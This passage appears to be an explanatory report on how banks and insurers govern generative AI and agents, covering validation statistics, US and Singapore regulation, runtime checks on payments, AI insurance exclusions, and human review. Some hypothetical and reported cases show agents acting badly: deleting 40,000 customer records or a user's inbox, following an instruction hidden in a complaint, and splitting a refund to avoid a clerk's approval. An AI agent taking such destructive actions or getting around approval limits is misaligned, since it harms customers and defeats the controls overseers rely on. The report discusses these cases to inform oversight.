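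## How do banks control generative AI and AI agents?

Banks control language models and agents more by limiting what they can do after launch than by the pre-launch testing they use for statistical models. Testing works less well for these systems because they write text instead of estimating a number, usually come from a vendor, and may take several actions in a row. American regulators have left each bank to work out the limits under its general risk management. Singapore's regulator has issued guidelines for all AI in finance and backed an industry proposal for checking an agent's actions before they take effect.

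### Why validation fits these systems poorly

Suppose the bank with the credit-limit model adds an AI agent to answer cardholders who want a higher limit. The agent reads the customer's message, finds their income on an uploaded payslip, runs the credit-limit model and writes a reply. As with a drafted letter, no later event can prove the reply right or wrong. It might state the right limit but give the wrong reason, or promise to waive a fee that the bank always charges. The validators first have to decide which of these count as errors.

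Reviewers then have to read a sample of the replies. If they read 300 random replies and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. At 50,000 replies a month, that still allows up to 500 serious errors a month. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need to read about 3,000 replies without finding a serious error, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. A second language model could grade the replies faster, but the validators would have to check its grades against people's.

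The agent may also answer the same message differently each time. If it gets a question wrong on one run in 20, a single test will miss the mistake 95% of the time. Validators would have to ask that question about 60 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Customers will also send messages that no tester thought of, including attempts to talk the agent into a higher limit.

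If a vendor replaces the language model behind an agent, the bank's test results describe a system it no longer uses. The bank can ask for notice of changes in its contract, or stay on a fixed version if the vendor offers one. It can also test the agent every night on randomly selected questions, but it needs many questions to detect a change. Suppose an update doubles the error rate from 2% to 4%. With 100 questions, the expected number of errors rises from two to four, but an unchanged model would make four or more errors about one night in seven. With 500 questions, the expected number rises from 10 to 20, and an unchanged model would rarely make 20 or more errors.

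Chains of actions are even harder to validate. DBS Bank in Singapore uses chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents to help prepare credit memos. If each of 70 agents did its part correctly 99.9% of the time, and their errors were independent, about 7% of memos would contain at least one error. Later agents may correct some errors, which would lower that figure, but they may also build on others and make them harder to spot. A validator who tested the agents one at a time could therefore find each one highly accurate and still not know how many memos contain errors.

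The same thing can happen with only two components. The credit card agent might read an annual bonus on a payslip as monthly pay. The credit-limit model would then correctly calculate a limit from the wrong income, and validators examining that model would find no fault in it.

Agents can also choose the order of their steps. An agent with six tools that takes eight steps has about 1.7 million possible sequences, so nobody can test them all. But an agent can only do damage by acting, for example by raising a limit or sending a reply, and a bank can check those actions regardless of the steps that led to them.

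### Where American banks stand

SR 26-2, the new US model guidance, covers the credit-limit model but not the agent that uses it. A bank that followed only this guidance could test the model's arithmetic thoroughly but barely check whether the agent reads payslips correctly, even though errors are more likely there.

The regulators direct the bank to use its existing risk management for the agent, which in practice means its procedures for buying from vendors, protecting data, approving new products and complying with lending law. These would catch some problems. In a vendor review, the bank might ask whether it gets notice of updates, and in a security review, it might ask whether the agent can open other customers' files. But it would not necessarily check in either review how often the agent misreads a payslip.

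Domino, which sells software for managing AI models, says a bank has a "coverage gap" when these systems fall outside its model controls and it has no parallel framework for them. Domino has a commercial interest in pointing out this gap, but the payslip example suggests that it is real. An article in American Banker also criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI agents themselves. Another American Banker article argues that the excluded systems may still need governance, but that doesn't help a bank decide what to do with its agent this year.

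A bank can close part of the gap by adding agents to its model inventory anyway. Validators would still need new tests, but the bank would know which agents it had and which had not been tested.

Joint guidance on these systems probably won't come soon. In April, the OCC wrote that the agencies' promised request for information would come "in the near future". Three months later, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The request would only collect views, which the agencies would then need time to turn into guidance. For national banks, the OCC's November framework for examiners is a better clue to what their supervisor wants.

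### Singapore's guidelines for all AI in finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on AI Risk Management on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes generative AI and AI agents. If an American bank also used the credit card agent in its Singapore branch, the MAS guidelines would cover the agent there, even though the American model guidance does not.

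Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks across the AI's life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a firm is accountable for the AI used in its services even when someone else developed or operates it. A bank would therefore still be accountable for a wrong credit limit caused by a vendor's overnight update.

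The guidelines take effect in two stages, as Benicia Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from October 7, 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability by October 7, 2028. The order makes sense because a bank has to find and rate its AI uses before it can match controls to them. But a bank could rate its agent as highly material in October 2027 and have another year to meet the expectations on controls. MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents, so it could issue that guidance before the second deadline.

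MAS's November 2025 draft would have banks rate each AI use by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it. Impact is the harm an error could do. Complexity covers how hard the system is to understand and predict. Reliance includes how much autonomy the AI has and how much people oversee it. Xinhua's summary of the final version mentions proportionality to risk but not these three factors, so the draft helps explain the reasoning but may not match the exact test banks will apply.

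If the rating includes reliance as a factor, or autonomy as in Canada's guidance, it should rise when the bank removes the loan officer. For example, if the bank scores each factor from 1 to 3, the credit card agent might total 7 when an officer approves each limit and 8 when the agent changes limits by itself.

Reliance can also lead a bank to count the same person's approval twice. According to an article on Mondaq, the draft called for one rating of inherent risk and another of the residual risk that remains after controls. The officer's approval has already reduced the reviewed agent's score from 8 to 7. If the bank then subtracts another two points because approval is a control, the residual score is 5, and one officer's approval has lowered the rating by three points. The bank could avoid this by counting the approval only once, either under reliance or as a control.

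According to Mondaq, the draft said human oversight should include documented interventions and account for decision fatigue and automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A bank that records interventions can see whether the officer ever rejects a proposal. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the draft also linked the need for explanation to how much the bank relies on the AI, so a bank needs to be able to explain more when the AI effectively makes the final decision.

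MAS reported strong support for a proportionate, principles-based approach, but ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms and other financial companies in Asia, objected that the draft's scope was too wide and that its controls did not consistently scale with risk. The objection has some force for minor uses, because a bank may have hundreds of small AI features in its office software, and even a short assessment of each takes time. Leaving out a whole technology, as the American guidance does, is a cruder solution because it treats an agent that changes credit limits the same way as one that tidies meeting notes. Exempting only uses with negligible impact would save most of the work and still cover the agent that changes credit limits.

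### Checking an agent's actions before they take effect

The Singapore guidelines mostly concern how a bank organizes its controls. The white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) covers what happens just before an agent acts. "Runtime" means while the software is working, rather than when the bank tests or approves it. MAS published the paper with financial institutions and financial technology companies on July 3, 2026.

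The paper addresses the problem that agents act too fast for people to step in, according to Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*. It proposes checkpoints that keep an agent within limits the bank has set beforehand. The law firm WongPartnership says the framework covers how a bank should authorize an agent's actions, when human oversight should start, and what the bank should record about each decision. The paper's examples include payments by company treasuries, wealth management and dealings with clients, according to The Edge Singapore's *MAS partners industry to develop safeguards for AI agents in finance*.

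A bank might apply this to treasury payments, as in the following example with invented limits. A company lets its agent pay suppliers on an approved list, up to 50,000 dollars per payment and 200,000 dollars a day. The company also requires a person to approve any payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed in the past week, because changed details are a common sign of fraud. The agent can propose any payment, but separate software checks each proposal against these rules before the bank sends the money.

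| Proposed payment | Result of the check | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 dollars to a listed supplier | Within the limits | The bank pays |
| 38,000 dollars to a listed supplier whose bank details changed yesterday | Within the limits, but needs a person | The treasurer approves or refuses |
| 70,000 dollars to a listed supplier | Over the limit per payment | The bank blocks the payment |
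| 12,000 dollars for an invoice the company paid last month | Within the limits | The bank pays twice |

The first three results don't depend on how the agent reached its proposal, so the check works the same way after a vendor's update and for any of the millions of sequences of steps that validators couldn't test. The check is also much easier to validate than the agent, because a tester can submit a payment of $50,001 and see whether it goes through.

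The duplicate invoice gets through because nobody wrote a rule against it. The company can add one, but it will not anticipate every mistake. It could instead have a second language model judge whether each payment matches what the treasurer would want. That would catch a wider range of errors, but the second model accepts open-ended inputs and may change when the vendor updates it, so the company would face the original validation problem again. Fixed rules are better for setting the outer limits, with a model flagging unusual payments within them for a person to review.

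Records matter most for errors that the company discovers only later, like the duplicate invoice. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), SAFR's records support review, accountability and remediation when the outcome differs from what someone intended. To investigate the duplicate payment, the company would need to know which invoice the agent read, which version of the model it ran, which rules the software applied, and whether a person approved anything. The company could not tell why the payment happened from a log of only the amount and time.

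Ravi Menon, the former head of MAS, has argued that banks and wealth managers should limit agents' autonomy over clients' money. He asked why anyone would give an AI agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan Nai Lun, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). That is a sensible minimum, but the same written limits can allow an agent to trade far more. A manager who places ten trades a day of up to 100,000 dollars each can trade at most 1 million dollars a day. An agent with the same limit per trade could place 1,000 trades in a day, worth up to 100 million dollars. The manager's slower pace limits the daily total without a written rule, so a bank that uses an agent has to add a daily cap or a limit on the number of trades per hour.

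The Financial Stability Board raised the same concern in June 2026, warning that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Speed also limits how much a person can usefully review. If the treasury agent proposes 1,000 payments a day and the rules send 3% of them to the treasurer, the treasurer has 30 to review, and each payment is held until the treasurer decides. Reviewing all 1,000 in an eight-hour day would leave less than 30 seconds for each.

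SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate what MAS will require in future. A bank in Singapore could therefore meet every expectation in the guidelines with a different design. The government has nevertheless increased its support for the idea since July. In *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (2026), Gan, who chairs MAS, made safe transactions by agents one of three national AI missions for finance. MAS is also setting up a Future of Finance Institute that will write guides for deploying agents with suitable safeguards, according to *MAS establishes Future of Finance Institute to scale financial innovation* (2026) by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

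### What banks have shared about their own controls

In Singapore, MAS launched Project MindForge in mid-2023 to improve how financial firms manage AI risk, and a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies produced a toolkit, released in March 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* describes its two parts, a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice and a supplement of case studies in which participating firms describe their experiences and what they learned. Firms that volunteer for such a project are probably better organized than most, and they choose what to describe, so the case studies are more useful as a source of ideas for banks than as evidence of normal practice.

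Four days after the toolkit, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a separate handbook on guardrails. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, it works through two generic uses, summarizing documents and generating code. A person can read a summary or test code before anyone relies on it, so neither example requires a bank to decide what an agent may do with money unsupervised.

DBS's use of agents for credit memos is more ambitious, but it keeps the same basic safeguard, since people remain responsible for the final analysis. This gives the credit analyst who does the final review a demanding job. If 7% of memos contained an error, as in the earlier calculation, an analyst who handled 20 memos a week would need to find one or two faulty ones, with nothing to indicate which they were. Linking each figure in a memo to its source document would help the analyst check the most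 important figures quickly.

The most common control on agents in finance may be to keep them away from decisions about money, since few firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey used them for trades or payments. Neither this finding nor the Cloud Security Alliance's figure for firms that give agents autonomy measures how many firms check an agent's actions before they take effect. A survey could measure this by asking banks to name one action that their agent can propose but not carry out, and which system would stop it.

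## How do insurers treat AI that acts without review?

Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and on what terms, generally prefer a person to review an AI system's important decisions. But the best-known new policy wording excludes losses involving AI whether or not anyone approved the AI's work. Most cyber insurers have kept their cover, and a few specialists insure AI agents' mistakes. There is little public evidence that an approval step or an off switch makes insurance cheaper.

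### Cover that never mentions AI

A business can be insured against AI losses without having discussed AI with its insurer. Commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy for claims by outsiders, covers injuries and property damage unless an exclusion applies. If the drafting assistant's wrong reply about the recalled space heater led to a house fire, and the policy didn't mention AI, the insurer would probably handle the claim like any other fire claim.

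Lawyers call this arrangement "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with the "silent cyber" of about twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies were paying for hacking losses they had never priced. They excluded those losses and began to sell separate cyber policies. Insurers now worry that AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of identical ones. In Lyons' example, a badly calibrated vision system on a production line passes an entire run of defective goods before anyone notices.

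Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies are still silent on AI, which could lead to disputes over which kind of policy covers a claim. A retailer with four policies that might cover a loss, for example, may find that each insurer thinks another should pay.

### The ISO and Berkley exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three endorsements (additions that change a policy). The insurer W. R. Berkley had already written a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the ISO wording, and Insurance Journal describes Berkley's. The examples in the table are invented.

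| Exclusion | Policies it changes | What it removes | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from generative AI | The house fire after the AI-drafted reply |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury from generative AI | An AI-written advertisement that defames a competitor |
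| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage from generative AI | A fire caused by an AI-written mistake in a heater's manual |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability | Claims from any use, deployment or development of AI | A suit by shareholders over the directors' failure to supervise the refund agent |

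The ISO forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a trained system that can create content or responses. They have no exception for content that a person checked. The heater reply was assistive use because a clerk read the draft and decided to send it, but CG 40 47 could still remove coverage. The retailer might argue that the clerk's decision caused the fire, while the insurer might argue that the mistake began in the AI's draft. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that no leading case yet indicated how courts would read such exclusions.

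CG 40 47 would hardly affect the retailer's automated refund desk, because wrong refunds are a financial loss, which general liability insurance doesn't cover anyway. The endorsement could therefore remove cover for the retailer's least autonomous AI while changing little for its most autonomous.

Berkley's definition of AI is wider than ISO's. As Jones Day (2026) quotes it, the definition includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions as well as content. That would cover the bank's credit-limit model and probably a spam filter. The wording is close to that in the EU's AI Act, but omits the Act's phrase about "varying levels of autonomy". The phrase is unnecessary here because the exclusion applies at every level of autonomy.

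*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to insurers at Lloyd's of London, shows a specimen "absolute" exclusion with the same definition. The exclusion applies to use of AI "by any person or entity", so a supplier's AI could trigger it. It lists promises made by a chatbot, such as the discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented and the airline had to honor, and inadequate AI policies, procedures and training. Even excellent controls therefore don't restore a firm's cover, and a firm that customers or shareholders sue over poor controls isn't covered for that claim either.

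The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that similar exclusions are appearing in employment practices insurance, which covers claims by staff and job applicants. If a rejected applicant claimed that the retailer's CV-ranking tool discriminates by age, an absolute exclusion would apply even though the tool only advises a recruiter, just as it would if the tool had rejected the applicant by itself.

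An insurer could write an exclusion that does depend on review. *Insuring the AI Age* (Lior and Madhok, 2025) lists possible exclusions, including unsupervised AI use under professional indemnity policies and unreviewed AI content under media liability policies. The law firm Haynes Boone reminds buyers that exclusions are negotiable, and quotes one from an actual policy that removes coverage for claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. A retailer facing that wording could ask the insurer to limit it to actions that took effect without a person's approval, which would restore coverage for the heater reply.

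Nobody has published a good count of the policies that carry these exclusions. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites 2,369 generative AI exclusion "records" in force across 49 states by mid-2026. That figure comes from an article in the trade publication Insurance Business, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), whose headline refers to policies instead of records. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that aims to give underwriters evidence about AI risk, told Hinton that an insurer can file an exclusion without applying it. *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, reports only that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies.

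ISO's AI exclusions for general liability policies are optional. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Startups that sell AI insurance have a reason to make the exclusions sound universal, and one pitch on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator calls them "the default" for those policies.

### An agent that deletes data it was allowed to delete

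Cyber insurers have mostly explained how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) draws on eight executives and analysts. The insurer QBE still treats losses as covered when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley says its customers want AI risks included in broad cyber policies. Competition probably discourages exclusions, since US cyber insurance prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row by early 2026, according to Insurance Business' *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage*. An insurer that added a broad exclusion could easily lose customers.

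This approach works well when AI helps a criminal break in, but less well when an agent does damage with access the firm gave it. Suppose the retailer lets an agent correct customer records. A manager asks it to remove duplicates, and overnight it deletes the records of 40,000 real customers. The retailer has to rebuild the database, loses three days of online sales, and receives claims from customers who lost their store credit.

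The retailer would turn to its cyber policy first, because these policies often pay for restoring systems and for lost business. But most are written for a specific security event, such as an intruder or an employee who steals data. The agent used its own account and stayed within its permissions, so the insurer could say that no security event occurred. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have "no conventional attacker" and possibly no unauthorized use of credentials.

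Some cyber policies also cover a "system failure" that wasn't caused by an attack. The retailer would argue that the agent failed, and the insurer might reply that it ran normally and made a bad decision. According to Claims Journal, some insurers may treat a costly autonomous decision as a non-cyber event if the agent acted as designed. Coverage could therefore depend on the agent's autonomy, even if the policy never mentions it.

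The other policies offer less. According to Lior and Madhok, property insurance does not cover lost data, and general liability insurance does not cover purely financial loss. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, neither of which occurred here. Errors and omissions insurance pays for professional mistakes that harm others, so it might cover the customers' claims. But Chubb, a large insurer, warns buyers in *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* to check whether an AI error falls within the policy's definition of "professional services", and a shop that keeps customer records may not be providing any.

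The retailer could also blame the company that built the agent. That developer may reply that the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it excessive access, according to a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures agents, covered in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. In this example the developer would have a point, because an agent that removes duplicates doesn't need permission to delete 40,000 records in a night.

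The answer would change if a customer had hidden an instruction in a complaint telling the agent to delete the records, because the retailer could then blame an attacker. Chubb lists cyber insurance as the likely cover when such an instruction makes a chatbot disclose customer data, though buyers would need to check that the policy covers malicious acts of that kind. To show whether a hidden instruction caused the deletion, the retailer needs a record of what the agent read, which can be hard to get. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article by the actuary Li, describes how the agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. The audit trail was thin, and the agent might behave differently if someone repeated the request.

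Narrow permissions might support an insurance claim as well as limit the damage. If the retailer had forbidden the agent to delete more than 100 records a day and the agent got around the limit, the retailer could argue that the access was unauthorized. It couldn't argue this if the agent's permission were unlimited. The argument would depend on how the policy defines unauthorized access, including whether the definition covers the firm's own software.

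A clerk's approval of the AI's action would make the loss look more like an ordinary employee's mistake, which insurers understand better. But without an attacker, a policy that requires a security event still would not cover it.

Wrong payments raise the same kind of dispute. Chubb gives the example of a finance department's AI tool that pays the wrong beneficiary, and says the question is whether this was fraud or error. Many crime policies do not cover pure error. If the retailer's agent overpays customers, the retailer probably bears the loss itself, so the refund cap matters more than the insurance policy.

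### Insurance written for AI

Under affirmative cover, an insurer expressly agrees to pay for certain AI losses. Armilla sells it as a separate policy with total limits of up to $25 million. Covered losses include claims from AI errors, unintended disclosure of private data, and agents' "incorrect decisions and failures to escalate". The last of these closely fits automated use, where an agent might pay a $180 refund when it should have passed the case to a clerk.

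AI insurance usually pays when someone else makes a claim against the policyholder. Armilla's policy might pay if customers sued over their deleted store credit, but the retailer's cost of rebuilding its own database doesn't come from a customer's claim. The insurance broker Vouch gives an example close to the refund desk, in which a company sells a customer service chatbot and an online shop complains that it calculates the wrong refunds. AI insurance pays to defend the chatbot's seller against the shop. The shop benefits only if its claim against the seller succeeds.

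Other products pay out when a model performs worse than an agreed measure. Hinton's article describes cover that depends on measurable AI performance, and Claims Journal lists underperforming models among the risks that specialists such as Munich Re, Armilla and AXA XL target. In a hypothetical policy, an insurer might pay for errors above a rate of 1%. If the retailer's agent makes 1,000 refunds a day and 3% are wrong by 40 dollars each, the policy would pay for 20 of the 30 wrong refunds, or 800 dollars a day. The retailer would need to review a random sample of refunds to prove the error rate, and it should do this even without insurance.

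AXA XL's addition to its cyber policies covers much less of an ordinary firm's AI use. Life Insurance International reports that it is for businesses that develop their own generative AI models and covers risks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. It does not cover risks from ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks*.

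HSB, a Connecticut insurer, has introduced cover for small and midsize businesses that closely matches what the CG 40 47 exclusion removes. According to Hartford Business Journal's *CT insurer rolls out AI liability coverage*, it covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising harm. But Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported in August that no "admitted" insurer, meaning one licensed in the buyer's state, offered a replacement for the lost cover. A buyer should therefore check what HSB can sell in the buyer's state before accepting the exclusion.

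AIUC goes furthest in requiring tests before offering insurance. It has written a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and arranges audits that check whether an agent can be made to leak data, invent facts or act dangerously. *What is AIUC-1?*, by the voice-agent company ElevenLabs, reports that the company's agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, which made it possible to insure the agents its customers deploy.

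The testing is substantial, but it averages only about 417 tests per category. Even if an agent passed all 417 and the tests resembled real requests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.7% (with 95% confidence). The certificate also covers only the seller's agents as tested. If the retailer connects one to its payment system and raises the refund cap, the main risk may come from settings the auditors never saw.

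Kenneally told Hinton that specialist policies are usually narrow and that their coverage limits can be low compared with the risk. Large firms may not want them. In Anat Lior's research, a risk manager at a major retailer said the company had bought no AI insurance and relied on its existing policies and its own money.

### Do approval steps or off switches change the terms?

The best evidence comes from *E/Insuring the AI Age* (Lior, 2025), a study of underwriters, brokers and companies that use AI. According to a summary Lior wrote with Madhok, an analyst at the broker WTW, underwriters generally support having a person involved in critical AI decisions. Some will insure fully autonomous AI, but often with lower coverage limits or on strict conditions. Lior and Madhok give no figures for how much lower the limits are or how many insurers do this.

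Application forms are a good test of whether insurers account for human review, because an insurer can't adjust its terms for a control it hasn't asked about. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* describes a Philadelphia Indemnity form with questions about the share of the applicant's revenue that comes from AI software and services, and about its use of generative AI in content. The answers would not help an insurer distinguish the retailer's reviewed refund desk from its automated one.

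Underwriters are beginning to ask for more detail, at least from professional firms. The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report requests for evidence of acceptable use policies, staff training and "human-in-the-loop protocols". Hopkins, also a lawyer, suggests that insurers should ask who will check the AI's output and what their qualifications are. This is more useful than asking whether a person is involved, because it gives the insurer some idea of whether that person could spot an error. However, the suggestion doesn't show that any insurer asks these questions.

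The table separates what is in documents from what people say about the market. A dash means that neither these documents nor these people address the point.

| Feature | Policy wording and forms | What brokers and lawyers report | What sellers claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The ISO and Berkley exclusions apply at any level | Fully autonomous AI often gets lower limits or strict conditions (Lior and Madhok) | Armilla covers agents' incorrect decisions |
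| Human approval | No exception in the ISO or Berkley exclusions | Underwriters favor it and have begun to ask about it | – |
| Shutdown or override | – | Underwriters may ask whether a person can override the AI (Lior and Madhok) | The startup Harbor plans to block agents' bad actions |
| Tests or certification | – | Documented safety checks help in underwriting (Lior and Madhok) | Prices at AIUC will reflect an agent's safety, and certification makes insurance possible |

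Fortune (2025) reported the claim about AIUC's prices when the company launched. The claim is plausible because AIUC sees the audit results, but it described a plan. To know how much an approval step changes the price, a buyer would need quotes for the same agent with and without that step.

Underwriters may like human approval partly because it makes a later failure look like human error, which traditional insurance readily covers. Lior and Madhok note that scholars call the approver a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame but has little power to prevent the harm.

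An insurer whose application form asks only whether a person approves each refund could therefore prefer the worse refund desk. By the earlier figures, a fault costs the retailer 4,000 dollars at a reviewed desk whose clerks approve everything without reading it, and 800 dollars at an automated desk with a lower cap and a quick alert.

### Insurers as enforcers

Lior and Madhok describe insurers as quasi-regulators because they can make controls a binding condition of the policy, such as regular audits for bias or a rule that a person must review AI output in high-stakes cases. A firm that broke the condition could lose its cover. That is a stronger threat than American bank regulators now make over their model risk guidance, which they have said they will not enforce through criticism.

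But these are examples of what underwriters "might" require, and the threat of a refused claim usually takes effect only after a loss. Suppose a retailer's policy requires a clerk to approve refunds above 50 dollars, and the agent splits a 180-dollar refund into payments of 50 dollars or less, which no clerk sees. The condition does not stop the payments. The insurer may later refuse the claim, arguing that the retailer broke the condition, and the retailer would reply that no single payment was above 50 dollars.

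Chubb advises buyers to ask which payment controls an underwriter expects, such as a second approval or a call to a known number, and whether these will be "warranties", meaning promises in the policy to keep a control in place. Whether a control is a warranty matters to the retailer because its controls will change. If it states on its application in January that clerks approve every refund, then automates the refund desk in March, the application will be out of date for the rest of the year. The manager who turns off the approvals may never have seen the policy, so the retailer should have its risk team tell the insurer when a use changes tier.

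According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the startup Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk. This resembles the checks on agents' payments that Singapore's financial regulator has backed, except that Harbor would pay for some of its own mistakes. That gives it a good incentive to check carefully if it has enough money to pay. Harbor had raised 10 million dollars by October 2026.

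### Why the controls are hard to price

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but there are few for AI agents. Lior and Madhok report that insurers compare AI with familiar risks, work through scenarios, and in some cases collect their own records of lawsuits and near misses. Lawsuits involving AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited in Insurance Journal. But the largest categories the article lists are patents, copyright and privacy, which offer little evidence of what happens when an agent pays refunds without approval.

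If an insurer has covered 300 firms with automated refund desks for a year and none has had a serious loss, it can be 95% confident that a firm's yearly chance of one is below about 1%. If such a loss costs a million dollars, the fair yearly premium per firm, before expenses, could range from almost nothing to about 10,000 dollars.

Insurers would need a lot of data to price a human approval step. If serious losses hit 1% of desks where AI acts without review and 0.5% of desks where a person approves its actions each year, an insurer would have to observe about 4,700 desks of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. By then, the firms would probably have changed models. Any discount insurers give for human approval today is therefore likely based on judgment rather than claims data.

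Insurers also face the risk that one model fails at many clients at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms that each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the firms use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average payout is the same, but the insurer now needs access to $1 billion.

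Human approval may be worth more to an insurer than its effect on any single firm suggests. If the same AI error appears at 1,000 firms, the clerks reviewing it will differ in what they notice, so at least some firms would stop it early and could warn the others. A thousand automatic reviewers built on the same model might all miss it. The advantage of human approval disappears if the error is so convincing that nearly every clerk accepts it.

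A widespread failure might be too large for insurers to cover, even with good controls. AIUC, which sells insurance against AI agents' failures, estimates that an AI catastrophe would cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Nobody has enough data to make such an estimate reliable. Lior and Madhok mention proposals for governments to share the most extreme losses, as many countries do for terrorism.

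Finally, insurers can't easily see the controls they would like to reward. Cyber insurers are used to asking about login security, software updates and intrusion detection, but none of these can establish that an AI's authorized decision is correct. Kenneally looked at 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 329 of them (92%) and would have helped only partly in the other 28. Kenneally classified the incidents and has a company that would benefit from the conclusion, and public incident databases favor newsworthy cases. Still, the finding fits the case of the deleted customer records, where the agent logged in properly and there was no intruder.

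To learn whether the clerks at the refund desk really review anything, an insurer would need the retailer's approval records, including how often clerks refuse and how long they take. Accepting a yes on an application form is much less work for both sides. But the retailer can then relax the control once it has bought the policy, and it has less reason to maintain it because the insurer now pays for part of the losses.

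### The argument over exclusions

Lam defends AI exclusions by arguing that an insurer has to be willing to accept a risk for the premium it receives. Without the option to exclude AI, an underwriter who can't price it might refuse to insure the business at all. A retailer would then lose its cover for injuries from wet floors and falling shelves because it uses a chatbot. Exclusions also spare firms that use little AI from paying for the risks of those that use a lot.

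Brokers, who arrange insurance for businesses, object to excluding AI as a whole. Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer argued that when AI is only a new version of an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. For example, if a house burns down, a broad exclusion could make the insurer's payment depend on whether the cause was the AI's draft, the clerk's carelessness or the faulty heater.

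Harrington (2026), in *AI Exclusions*, replaces "AI" with "computers" in Berkley's wording to show how much it would exclude. A policy that excluded any use of a computer by anyone would be nearly useless, and AI is becoming just as common in office work. Brokers earn money by selling cover, so one would expect them to oppose its removal. According to Lior and Madhok, they have also tended to reassure clients that existing policies are enough for AI, an assurance that exclusions would make untrue.

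The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to meet the need for AI cover, as it did for earlier new forms of liability. They recommend dealing with AI liability in separate categories, because bodily injury, for instance, may not raise the same issues as other harms. Separate categories would also improve the exclusions. The strongest reason to exclude anything is that one model might fail at a thousand clients in the same week. An insurer can address that by capping its total payments for any single model's failure, and some cyber insurers are already discussing exclusions for such events. The space heater letter poses no such threat, because it was a single wrong letter that a clerk had read before sending, and general liability insurers have long priced mistakes like that.

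## Does human review catch AI errors?

Human reviewers often miss more AI errors than they catch. In recent experiments, people checking AI output caught between 14% and 82% of the errors researchers planted, depending mostly on the task and the kind of error. The retailer's clerks in the earlier examples block 80% of errors, which is near the top of that range.

### Why reviewers miss errors

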